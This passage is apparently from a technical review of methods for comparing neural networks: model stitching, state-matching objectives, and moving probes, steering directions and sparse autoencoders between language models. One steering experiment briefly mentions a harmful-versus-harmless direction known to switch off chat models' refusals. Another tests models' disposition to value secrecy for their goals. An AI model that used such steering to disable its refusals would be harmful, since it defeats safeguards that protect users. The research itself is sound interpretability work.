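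Smith and colleagues tested a version of that flip on real networks. They joined a digit network to itself and trained the stitching layer with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 should come out as an 8. This worked at the later layers, though accuracy dropped at the early ones. The network's state for a 7 can't mean the same thing as its state for an 8, because the network can tell them apart. They also spread out the random clusters. For a digit network that was 98% accurate, joining at one depth gave 99.7% accuracy when the clusters had a radius of 0.5 and 96.0% when they had a radius of 1.0. This drop is small, but it is in the direction the explanation predicts.

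Defenders of stitching can reasonably object that in the experiments with colour patches, noise and bird songs, the joined network performs a task that the home network never learned, and that Bansal and colleagues never proposed comparing networks that way. Smith and colleagues accept that they left the original setting, but say they had to in order to rule out leaked information. The colour-into-digit join on matched images stays closer to the original setting, because both networks can solve that task.

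Another defence is the control with untrained early layers, which Bansal and colleagues used to check that the stitching layer wasn't responsible for the join's success. This control would have revealed the problem with the colour-patch result. An untrained ResNet-18 feeding the digit network also reached 100% on colour patches, because even random layers keep ten colours apart, and a linear probe can read the colour perfectly from the untrained network's states at every depth. The control's result depends on the data. When Smith and colleagues used digits on random backgrounds and a different architecture, VGG19, the joins from an untrained network got worse with depth, as Bansal and colleagues had found.

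Successful joins near the output are therefore as hard to interpret as those near the input. Any set of states that separates the classes is enough for such a join to succeed, and a linear probe would establish this separation with less computation. Smith and colleagues accordingly describe the stitching layer and the home network's late layers together as an elaborate probe.

### Matching hidden states instead of labels

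The obvious fix is to train the stitching layer to match the home network's internal states directly, instead of training it on labels. This rules out the noise trick, because a random vector doesn't come from an input, so the home network has no corresponding state to match.

Balogh and Jelasity tested how well each kind of join identifies corresponding layers. They trained copies of one design from different random starts and, for each layer in one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. In ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, label-trained joins found the right layer 35% of the time, direct matching 66% and CKA 96%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In a small vision transformer with twelve blocks, label-trained joins found it 10% of the time, direct matching 12% and CKA 35%, compared with 8% for guessing. Direct matching was therefore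 a clear improvement for the convolutional network but barely better than chance for the transformer.

Direct matching does better at detecting lost information. Balogh and Jelasity removed information from a layer's states in steps and checked whether each similarity score fell along with the accuracy of a linear probe on what was left. Across three datasets and both designs, the rank correlation between score and accuracy (1 means the same ordering) was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

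Athanasiadis and colleagues call their compromise, which matches the home network's states at the join and at every later layer before the output, *functional latent alignment*. If $H_{\ell \to m}$ stands for the home network's layers after $\ell$ up to $m$, and $K$ for its total number of layers, the objective is

$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K-\ell}\sum_{m=\ell}^{K-1} \frac{\lVert H_{\ell \to m}(s(N_{\le \ell}(x))) - H_{\le m}(x)\rVert}{\lVert H_{\le m}(x)\rVert}\right]$$

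The term for $m = \ell$ is direct matching.

Neither objective solves the problem. Athanasiadis and colleagues added to each CIFAR-10 photograph a pixel whose colour indicates the class, and trained a network on these marked images. That network does little better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it has learned to use the pixel and almost nothing about the objects. They joined it to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Whether they trained the stitching layer on labels, on the home network's outputs, on its states or with functional latent alignment, the joined network agreed closely with the home network at the deep layers. The marked images contain both the pixel and the object, and in deep layers both networks' states group the images by class, so one set of states can be mapped to the other.

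### Testing what each network ignores

A better test has to separate the cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues do this with *identically represented inputs*, which are different images that one network represents in almost the same way. They start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the new network's state at the join is nearly the state it has for a real photograph $x$:

$$\frac{\lVert N_{\le \ell}(x') - N_{\le \ell}(x)\rVert}{\lVert N_{\le \ell}(x)\rVert} \le \rho$$

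where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They make one such image $x'$ for each training photograph, train the stitching layer on the artificial images, and test it on real ones.

An artificial image with the right pixel on a background of noise could put the pixel network in the same state as a marked photograph of a cat. The ordinary network doesn't use the pixel, so its output on that image has nothing to do with cats. Training then pairs the pixel network's "cat" state with an unrelated target, and the stitching layer can't learn a map that works on real photographs. If both networks had used the same features, the ordinary network would have treated the artificial image as a cat too, and the join would still have worked.

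The method needs an objective in which the home network sees the artificial images. This rules out training on labels, because each label is copied from the original photograph. Label training was still useful as a check, since it worked about as well on the artificial images as on real ones, which suggests the artificial images were not just badly made.

With the artificial images, agreement between the pixel network and the home network fell to chance. Agreement stayed higher for a copy with a different random start, and was in between for a network first trained without labels. The invariance-aware test also gave a different result for networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Stitching with labels had suggested that these networks are interchangeable with ordinary ones, but under the new test only pairs of networks trained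 this way stayed close to each other.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested whether the stitching layer picks up cues that neither network had learned. They joined a network trained on ten ImageNet classes to a CIFAR-10 network, using images marked with class-coloured pixels that were new to both. Then they measured how much agreement dropped when they reassigned the pixel colours among the classes. The stitching layer used the pixels under every ordinary objective. With the artificial images, the drop was often close to zero.

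The test has been tried only on image classifiers, and no independent measure of "really similar" exists to check it against. The best objective also varies with the network's design. For a small vision transformer, direct matching was best at suppressing the unseen pixels, while matching the home network's outputs gave transformers the highest agreement but let more of the pixel cue through. The score measures agreement with the home network's predictions, so it shows whether two networks respond to the same features, but not whether the new network's own mistakes can be predicted.

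### Swapping states in both directions

*Model Alignment Search*, by Satchel Grant, addresses a different weakness of stitching. A stitching layer replaces the home network's whole state and works in only one direction. Grant's method swaps just part of a state and requires the swap to work in both directions.

It learns a rotation (with a scaling factor) $Q_i$ for each network $i$. Let $D$ be a matrix that keeps the first $d$ entries of a vector and sets the others to zero. If network $i$ has state $h_i$ and network $j$ has state $h_j$, the altered state is

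$$h_i' = Q_i^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\big)$$

The method rotates both states, combines the first $d$ entries from network $j$ with the rest from network $i$, rotates the result back, and lets network $i$ continue from there. Training adjusts the rotations until network $i$ does what network $j$ would have done. Training also includes swaps within each network, which push everything that matters for behaviour into those $d$ entries. The reported score is for the direction of transfer that works worst.

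Grant tested this mostly on small recurrent networks that count. The network reads up to 20 symbols, then emits the same number of response symbols and stops. If network $i$ has read three symbols and network $j$ seven, a successful swap makes network $i$ emit seven. Between networks with different random starts, the swaps worked with as few as four entries, and ordinary stitching was nearly perfect with a rank-two matrix. Grant's explanation is that stitching overwrites the entire state, so it needs only one adequate state for each behaviour, and it can also use parts of the new network's state that don't affect that network's own output.

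The method can also find differences that similarity scores miss. The hidden states of counting transformers and counting recurrent networks were fairly similar by CKA, but swapping states between them mostly failed. Earlier work had shown that these transformers recompute the count from the whole sequence at every step, so a change to one state doesn't carry forward as it does in a recurrent network. A probe might still be able to read the count from a transformer's state despite this difference in computation.

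In a more practical trial, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But swaps between two non-toxic models did not work significantly better than the mixed swaps, so the method only partly worked as a detector.

The counting experiments can't show whether one network's states predict that network's own mistakes. Grant trained every counting network to more than 99.99% accuracy, so predicting what network $j$ would do was practically the same as predicting the right answer, and there were almost no mistakes to transfer.

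Swapping also often creates a state that the network wouldn't normally produce, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the states for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of a state at $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of one at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. They found that three common intervention methods produce such states in real networks. The difference from ordinary states is harmless if it lies in directions that the later layers ignore, but misleading if it sets off computations that the network wouldn't normally run. As a partial fix, they add a training term that pulls altered states towards recorded natural ones. In an experiment on a seven-billion-parameter language model,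 this reduced the difference without lowering accuracy.

Making the map more powerful doesn't help. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm, and shows that such maps can be trained even for networks that don't solve the task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows a milder effect with linear maps, where two layers that look far apart under rotations alone can look nearly identical if any affine map is allowed.

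### When the best fit is the wrong network

If a flexible map lets many networks fit the same data, a good fit is weak evidence about which network produced the data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) measures how severe this problem is, using human judgements from the THINGS dataset. In about 4.5 million trials, people saw three photographs drawn from a set of 1,854 pictures of objects and picked the odd one out.

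To predict these choices from a vision network, Avitan and Golan put the network's final hidden states for all the pictures in the rows of a matrix $X$, multiplied by a trained matrix $W$, and computed the similarity of every pair of pictures:

$$S = (XW)(XW)^{\top}, \qquad P(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T) + \exp(S_{ac}/T) + \exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

Picture $a$ is likely to be the odd one out when $b$ and $c$ are similar. The constant $T$ sets how random the choices are, and they tuned it to make each network about as inconsistent as people are. (One person's choice matches the majority of the others 67.8% of the time.)

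They fitted 20 networks to the human data in this way. Then they picked one of them, had it generate artificial choices on new triplets, and fitted all 20 from scratch to those choices. The network that generated the data should predict held-out choices best. They repeated this 30 times for each network and each amount of data, and counted how often the generating network did predict best.

When trained on thousands of choices, the method ranked the right network first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The figure was still under 50% at 100,000 choices, the size of a typical small experiment, and below 80% at 4.2 million. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help, and adding ten more candidates lowered the figure to about 70%. With those 30 candidates, the method identified even the type of training only 73.7% of the time. One network, OpenAI's CLIP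 ResNet-50, often ranked first on data that other networks had generated.

On the real human choices, a large vision transformer scored 53.7% with no fitting ($W$ left as the identity) and CLIP ResNet-50 scored 47.8%. With $W$ fitted as a full matrix, they scored 59.3% and 59.6%. Fitting raised both scores, but it also replaced the transformer's 5.9-point lead with a 0.3-point lead for CLIP ResNet-50. Avitan and Golan found throughout that more freedom in $W$ improved predictions but made the networks harder to tell apart. The method most often failed to recover the networks whose geometry had to change most to fit the human data.

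This study used simulated behaviour and one task, and Avitan and Golan don't claim that the same numbers hold for brain recordings. The true network was always among the candidates, which made it easier to identify. Someone predicting a particular network from another's states can get high held-out accuracy with a full matrix and still have matched the wrong network.

### Controls worth asking for

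A reader can ask for several checks before accepting that a join, or any other fitted map between networks, means what its authors say.

The first controls are random states, because they take little compute. They can come from an untrained network, as *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* also suggests, or be random clusters in the style of Smith and colleagues, which test whether class separation alone is enough for a good score. Both have to use the same data and the same depth as the real comparison. The score also needs a fair upper reference, which is the home network joined to itself. Smith and colleagues found that this raised the digit network from 97.8% to 99.5% on the matched images, so the stitching layer was adding something of its own. Joining a network to itself can also lower performance. In *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), which joins transformers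 that classify sprays of particles from collisions, a network joined to itself kept between 29% and 99% of its performance, depending on depth. At the depth where it kept only 29%, a poor score for two different networks would be very weak evidence that they differ.

To see what score a measure gives when there is no relationship to find, the researcher matches each input's state in one network with a different input's state in the other and repeats the whole analysis. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) ran eight similarity measures on such shuffled pairs, and five stayed above zero, including Bures similarity at 0.26 to 0.29. If the real analysis reports the best of many pairs of layers, the shuffled one has to do the same. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a procedure that applies one shuffle to every layer, recomputes the score for every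 pair of layers, and uses the high end of the resulting scores as the threshold. After a correction of this kind, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the reported overall convergence between networks came from their width and depth, but that agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

For classifiers, a milder shuffle, which pairs each image with another of the same class before refitting the map, is more informative. If the score holds up, the map was conveying only the class. Smith and colleagues did something similar with autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it. They assigned a digit to each kind of garment, paired pictures of clothing with random images of the assigned digits, and trained a stitching layer on the pairs. The joined network turned pictures of clothing into blurry but recognisable digits.

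The most direct test of whether the map carries anything particular to one network is to use inputs on which the two networks' cues disagree, such as a 7 on the red background paired with 0. The colour network answers 0 and the digit network answers 7, so the joined network's output can be scored against each. On matched images the two networks always give the same answer, so matched data cannot distinguish them. Avitan and Golan likewise recommend choosing stimuli that make the candidate models disagree. Ashuach and colleagues apply the same idea to mistakes by rescoring language models on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

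Finally, a join can be tested on new data, but a random held-out split of the old dataset isn't enough. Avitan and Golan tested on new pictures in every simulation and still misidentified networks. A stronger test leaves whole classes out when fitting the map, for instance by training on the digits 0 to 7 and testing on 8 and 9. If a stitching layer has only learned where to send eight clusters, there is no reason to expect it to send a ninth to the right place. Mai and colleagues' stitching layer, trained on general photographs and then used on satellite images, passed a test of roughly this kind, though they added a new classifier on top.

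## Moving probes and steering directions between language models

A stitching layer trained on labels can create a correspondence between two networks' classes that wasn't there before. Language model researchers usually avoid this by fitting the map on ordinary text without labels. They also transfer one vector at a time instead of using the home network's whole second half. The vector may be a probe or a *steering direction*, which is added to a hidden state to change what the model does. For example, adding a direction found by comparing French and English text can make a model reply in French to an English prompt.

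A probe and a steering direction can be the same vector, but moving them to another model requires different conversions, and probes tend to keep more of their performance.

### Fitting the map on neutral text

Researchers again use paired inputs, here ordinary texts, and record one state per text at a chosen layer of each network. They then look for the matrix $M$ and the shift $b$ that best turn the home network's states into the new network's. Call the home network A and the new network B. Ridge regression solves

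$$\min_{M,\,b}\; \sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the conversion, much as in direct matching. The second penalises large entries in $M$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The penalty matters because a matrix between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million entries, enough to fit the quirks of a few thousand texts and then fail on new ones. The minimum again has a formula. If the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the two networks' states for the same texts, with each column shifted to average zero, then

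$$M^{\top} = (X_A^{\top} X_A + \alpha I)^{-1} X_A^{\top} X_B$$

and $b$ makes up the remaining difference between the two averages.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker, fits such maps between models from different companies, which split text into tokens differently. To keep the states comparable, they take the state at the last token of each text and end every text at a word boundary, so that the last token belongs to the same word in every model. They used 12,800 neutral texts from WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and chose $\alpha$ on 3,200 others. On those 3,200, the converted states accounted for 48% to 70% of the variation in B's states ($R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.70).

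They also fitted a separate map from B back to A, written $M_{B \to A}$. It is not the inverse of the forward map $M_{A \to B}$, because a matrix between networks of different widths is not invertible, and even at equal widths, two regressions with imperfect fits are not inverses of each other.

Neither fit uses text labelled for the concept. A converted vector can therefore work in B only to the extent that the map matches the two models' directions for that concept.

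### One rule for steering, another for probing

A steering direction is a displacement, or a change from one state to another. If A's state moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, its converted state moves by

$$\big(M_{A\to B}(h_A + \delta) + b\big) - \big(M_{A\to B}h_A + b\big) = M_{A\to B}\,\delta$$

The shift $b$ cancels, so a steering direction goes forward through the matrix alone.

A probe is a way of scoring a state, so what has to survive is the score. To use A's probe $w$ on a state of B, one can convert the state back to A and score it there:

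$$w \cdot h_A \approx w \cdot (M_{B\to A} h_B + b') = (M_{B\to A}^{\top} w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot b'$$

The vector $M_{B\to A}^{\top} w$ applies A's probe $w$ directly to B's activations. Here $M_{B\to A}$ is the matrix of the map from B to A. The map's offset $b'$ adds the constant $w \cdot b'$ to every score, which leaves AUROC unchanged.

Suppose that both networks have two-dimensional states and that converting from A to B doubles the first entry and halves the second:

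$$M_{A\to B} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{B\to A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

When moved from model A to model B, the vector (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2) if it is a probe and (2, 0.5) if it is a steering direction. Here are two inputs, scored by A's probe and by both candidate vectors in B.

| A's state | Score of (1, 1) on A | B's state | Score of (0.5, 2) on B | Score of (2, 0.5) on B |
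|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |

The probe rule reproduces A's scores exactly. The steering rule reverses the ranking of the two inputs, so a probe that ranked them correctly on A ranks them wrongly on B.

Using the probe rule to move a steering direction is just as bad. Adding (1, 1) to A's state (3, 1) gives (4, 2), which corresponds to (8, 1) in B. The correctly moved direction, (2, 0.5), takes B's state from (6, 0.5) to that point. The probe rule instead gives the direction (0.5, 2), which takes B's state to (6.5, 2.5). This corresponds to (3.25, 5) in A, so the push is a quarter of the intended size along the first axis and four times as large as intended along the second.

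The two rules gave the same result in the restaurant example because its map was a pure rotation. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so transposing the reverse map gives back the forward map. The rules give different results when the map stretches some directions more than others.

### Small and large models of the same family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested both rules on pairs of models that share a designer, a tokenizer and training data but differ in size. The pairs were Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Write $T_\uparrow$ for the affine map from the small model A up to the large model B, and $T_\downarrow$ for the map down. They trained the two maps together on web text, with the loss

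$$\begin{aligned} &\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A), h_B) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B), h_A) \\ &+ \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)), h_A) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)), h_B) \end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first line asks each map to reproduce the other model's state. The second asks that a state sent across and back come home unchanged, which pushes the two maps towards being inverses of each other. They set $\alpha$ to 1.

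One test of how much the maps preserve was to connect the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other. The score is next-token loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. Percentages compare the joined network with the model that supplies its late layers.

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
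|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to the original models', which overstates the match for Gemma. The 9B model's loss of 2.36 means that it typically gives the right next token a probability of about 9%, while the joined network's loss of 3.28 means a probability under 4%. The joined network also does worse than the 2B model alone, so it loses something that the 2B model could use. By contrast, joining GPT-2 small's early layers to GPT-2 medium's late layers gives a loss of 3.08, almost exactly that of GPT-2 small alone.

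The round trips went better. Sending the small model's state up and back raised its loss by less than 1% in every pair. Sending the large model's state down and back raised its loss by 4.7% for Pythia, 1.4% for GPT-2 and 13% for Gemma. Gemma's states lose some detail because they go from a width of 3,584 in the 9B model to 2,304 in the 2B model. But 13% is much less than 39%, so the narrower space can hold most of what the 9B model's late layers need. Much of the 39% must come from what the small model computes, or from how it represents the results.

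Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m's states for eight yes-or-no classification tasks, then applied them to Pythia-160m's states after mapping those states into the smaller model's representation space. On average, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160m itself. Both models are very small by current standards. The tasks also concern the input text, so the result is evidence that probes can read information both models represent, not that they can predict what the larger model will do.

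Steering results were less even. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers took the difference between a model's average state on tokens of that language and on English tokens. At each token, they set the state's component along this direction to its usual value for the target language. They tested this on 163 English prompts, none of which asked for another language. The table shows the percentage of replies in the target language for some of the 20 languages. Without steering, the percentage never exceeded 1%.

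| Target language | 9B with its own direction | 9B with the 2B's direction | 2B with its own direction | 2B with the 9B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |

The German steering direction transferred from the 2B model to the 9B model almost without loss, while the Czech one didn't transfer at all. Languages that are more common in the web text tended to transfer better. This may be because the map between the models was fitted almost entirely on English, with little Czech to learn from. The 9B model's own French direction produced French only 9% of the time, compared with 69% for the direction transferred from the 2B model, so a direction computed on the new network isn't always the best one available there.

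In instruction-tuned Gemma models, Chen and colleagues also tried directions for following formatting instructions, but these transferred poorly. They suspect this is because the directions came from the last token of a chat prompt, right after special formatting tokens that never occur in the web text used to fit the map. This result and the Czech one both suggest that a map is unreliable outside the region of states it was fitted on.

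### Moving a whole sparse autoencoder

The decoder that McCann rotated between copies of Pythia was a sparse autoencoder. It breaks a hidden state into a small number of active *features* out of a very long list. For a state $h$ of width $d$, it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $d$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest few. Training pushes the rebuilt state $\hat{h}$ to be close to $h$ and, in some designs, penalises every active feature. Each row of $W_e$ works like a probe that detects one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that feature adds to the rebuilt state. Ideally a person can say what each feature detects, such as the last comma in a list.

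Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, so moving one from a small model to a large one could save a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues convert the large model's state down, apply the small model's autoencoder, and convert the result back up. Every step apart from $\sigma$ is affine, so the whole chain collapses into a single new autoencoder for the large model. Write $P_\uparrow, b_\uparrow$ and $P_\downarrow, b_\downarrow$ for the matrices and shifts of the two maps. The new weights are

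$$W_e' = W_e P_\downarrow, \quad b_e' = W_e b_\downarrow + b_e, \quad W_d' = P_\uparrow W_d, \quad b_d' = P_\uparrow b_d + b_\uparrow$$

Both transfer rules apply here too. Each encoder row is a detector, so it transfers through the transpose of the reverse map, and each decoder column is a direction, so it transfers through the forward map.

However carefully the maps are fitted, the rank of $W_e P_\downarrow$ can't exceed the smaller model's width, because $P_\downarrow$ maps the larger model's state down to that width. For Gemma, this leaves at least 1,280 independent directions of the 9B state (3,584 minus 2,304) along which a change has no effect on any transferred feature. The rebuilt states likewise all lie in an affine subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. If the larger model encodes something only in the dimensions that $P_\downarrow$ discards, a probe transferred from the smaller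 model can't detect it.

The transferred autoencoders were much better than random ones but clearly worse than the originals. The fraction of unexplained variance rose from 0.21 on the small model to 0.42 on the large one for Gemma, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2, and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia. Chen and colleagues offer the rank limit as only a partial explanation.

The transferred autoencoder was useful as a starting point for further training, though. Reaching about 90% explained variance on Pythia-160m took 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch. This counts the computation for the maps, which is about a hundredth of that for one full autoencoder training run. There was no saving for small autoencoders.

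To find out which features transfer, Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences so that the structure stayed and the subject matter changed. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature as structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and as semantic otherwise. Structural features mostly transferred well. Semantic features split into a group that transferred very well and a group that hardly transferred. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific subject matter, which a smaller model's features could not cover.

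### Steering a large model from a small one

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for why an affine map should exist. They suppose that models trained on similar text with the same tokenizer share one large set of features, and that each model stores a different lower-dimensional projection of it. If both models activate the same features with the same strength on a given text, converting a state from one model to the other means undoing the first model's projection and applying the second's. Undoing a projection can't restore the information it discarded, so the map is only approximate even under this account.

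Bello and colleagues tested the account first on the features themselves. They took the decoder matrices of two sparse autoencoders, one for Gemma-2 2B and one for 9B, each with 16,384 features, and looked for a matrix that turns the 9B features into the 2B features. The leftover error, as a Frobenius norm, was about 114. They call this small because the 2B matrix has nearly 38 million entries and random matrices gave far larger errors. The comparison with random matrices is fair only if their entries are as small as the real ones. Sparse autoencoders usually fix each feature's direction at length 1, and if these did, the 2B matrix has a norm of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. Fitting 16,384 unrelated rows with 3,584 predictors explains about 22% of their variance by chance and leaves an error of $128 \times \sqrt{0.78} \approx 113$. So 114 is roughly what two unrelated sets of features would give.

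Their steering experiments are better evidence. They fitted a map from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B on ten million tokens of general text and steered with the difference between average states on two sets of prompts. One test used the direction that separates harmless requests from harmful ones, which earlier work had shown can switch off a chat model's refusals. A direction found on either model had about the same effect on the other as the other's own direction, as judged by GPT-4.1 on 15 replies at each steering strength. Another test used multiple-choice questions about a model's dispositions, such as whether it would agree that secrecy helps it reach its goals. The direction mapped from 2B shifted the 9B model's preference between the two answers, and these shifts correlated closely with those produced by the 9B's own direction.

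They convert a steering vector $v$ to $Av + p$, although the shift $p$ cancels out under the steering rule. Including $p$ adds the same vector to every direction they transfer. If $p$ were much longer than $Av$, a direction and its opposite would end up pointing nearly the same way. Their good results suggest that the shift did little harm in these models, but using $Av$ alone is safer.

Bello and colleagues limited the hypothesis to models with a shared tokenizer and similar training data. They left open whether it holds between different model families, or between models when one is hundreds of times larger than the other.

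### Across Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker move both probes and steering directions between the same models, which come from different families, so they can compare how much performance each loses in the transfer. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions and read at a layer a little under halfway through. The main concepts are truthfulness, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews.

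They first asked whether one direction is best for both jobs inside a single model. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average states of the two classes, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class, averaged over the two. They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

The direction avoids axes along which examples of the same class vary a lot when $\lambda$ is small, and becomes the mean difference when $\lambda$ is large. For example, suppose two classes differ by (1, 1) on average, but within each class the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The best probe is close to (1, 0.11), because the second entry is mostly noise. Adding the mean difference, (1, 1), moves a state from the mean of one class to the mean of the other.

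Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared steering effects at equal side effects, measured by how much the intervention changed next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of a positive over a negative word after "Overall, the experience was".

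In all three models and for both concepts, the best probe and the best steering direction lay in different parts of this family. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. The split is clearest in Gemma, where the mean difference barely separates the classes (AUROC 0.60 for truthfulness) but still steers the model.

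They then moved the probe and steering directions between models, using a different rule for each. For probes, they report how much of the above-chance performance was retained. For steering, they report the effect of the borrowed mean difference divided by the effect of the new model's own mean difference. The table gives both as percentages.

| Home → new | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
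|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept 81 to 91%, steering directions kept 44 to 93%, and the probe kept more in 11 of the 12 comparisons. (Bakker and Louizos reach a similar result for probes without fitting any map, by comparing each state to a shared set of examples, which raised their Llama-to-Mistral score from 48.0 to 94.0.)

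The choice of rule mattered as much as expected from the algebra. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to move probes into Gemma, retention fell to between −10% and 17%. When they used the probe rule to move Gemma's steering directions to the other two models, the effect was between −13% and 7%. A pure rotation, for which the two rules agree, moved probes about as well as the regression did in 10 of the 12 cases. It did clearly worse in the other two, which moved sentiment probes into Gemma.

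The comparison settles little by its own criteria, which were set before it was run. A concept counted as strongly shared in a role (probing or steering) if the ratio was at least 0.8, and weakly shared if it was below 0.5. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive because steering fell between the two thresholds. One (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma) counted as shared for probing only, and two counted as shared for both. The 12 comparisons are also not independent, because they come from three models and an oddity of Gemma's affects eight of them.

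Part of the gap comes from how AUROC behaves near its maximum. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width whose centres lie $d'$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to $d' = 2.66$. A borrowed probe that has lost a third of that separation has $d' = 1.77$ and an AUROC of 0.895, so it still keeps 84% of the above-chance score. Measured by $d'$, the borrowed probes kept 65 to 79%, and they beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons instead of 11. All six truthfulness comparisons still favoured the probe, but only three of the six for sentiment did.

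The maps also fitted the concept texts much less well than the neutral ones, with $R^2$ of 0.13 to 0.47 against 0.48 to 0.70. The values were lowest for truthfulness. Some of the steering loss may therefore come from the maps' poor fit, and a map fitted on more varied text might recover part of it.

### Reading whether the new model will answer

Sadeghi and Becker's third concept is closer to the new network's own behaviour than truth and sentiment, which are facts about the input. They tested whether a question is "unknown" to a model, meaning that none of the model's six answers was correct, on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. A probe for this label, borrowed from another model, reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93 on the new model's own labels, against 0.92 to 0.95 for that model's own probe. The borrowed probe kept 89 to 96% of the above-chance score, the highest share for any of the three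 concepts.

These scores don't show that the borrowed probe detects anything particular to the new model. The models' labels agreed well beyond chance (a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the questions ranged from famous subjects to obscure ones, so a probe that measured only the obscurity of the subject could do well on all three models. The scores cover all the questions. Ashuach and colleagues' check, which keeps only the questions on which two models differ, would show whether the probe detects something particular to the new model or only the subject's obscurity.

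The models were allowed to reply "I don't know" and did so on 57 to 78% of the questions. These abstentions made up 68 to 92% of the questions labelled "unknown", so the label mostly reflects whether a model abstained. Wrong answers are harder to predict. Depending on the pair of models, 9 to 63% of one model's confident errors were also confident errors for the other. Even a model's own probe separated uncertain from confident errors no better than a simple measure of how spread out the model's first-token probabilities were.

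Steering towards "unknown" transferred worse than probing for it. Adding Llama's own direction raised its abstention rate on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points, but adding Qwen's direction, moved into Llama, raised it by only 13 points. Across the six pairs, the borrowed direction had 30 to 79% of the native effect. The AUROC ceiling of 1 matters less here because the probes start further below it, and on the $d'$ scale the probe still kept a larger share of its native performance than the steering direction did in every pair.

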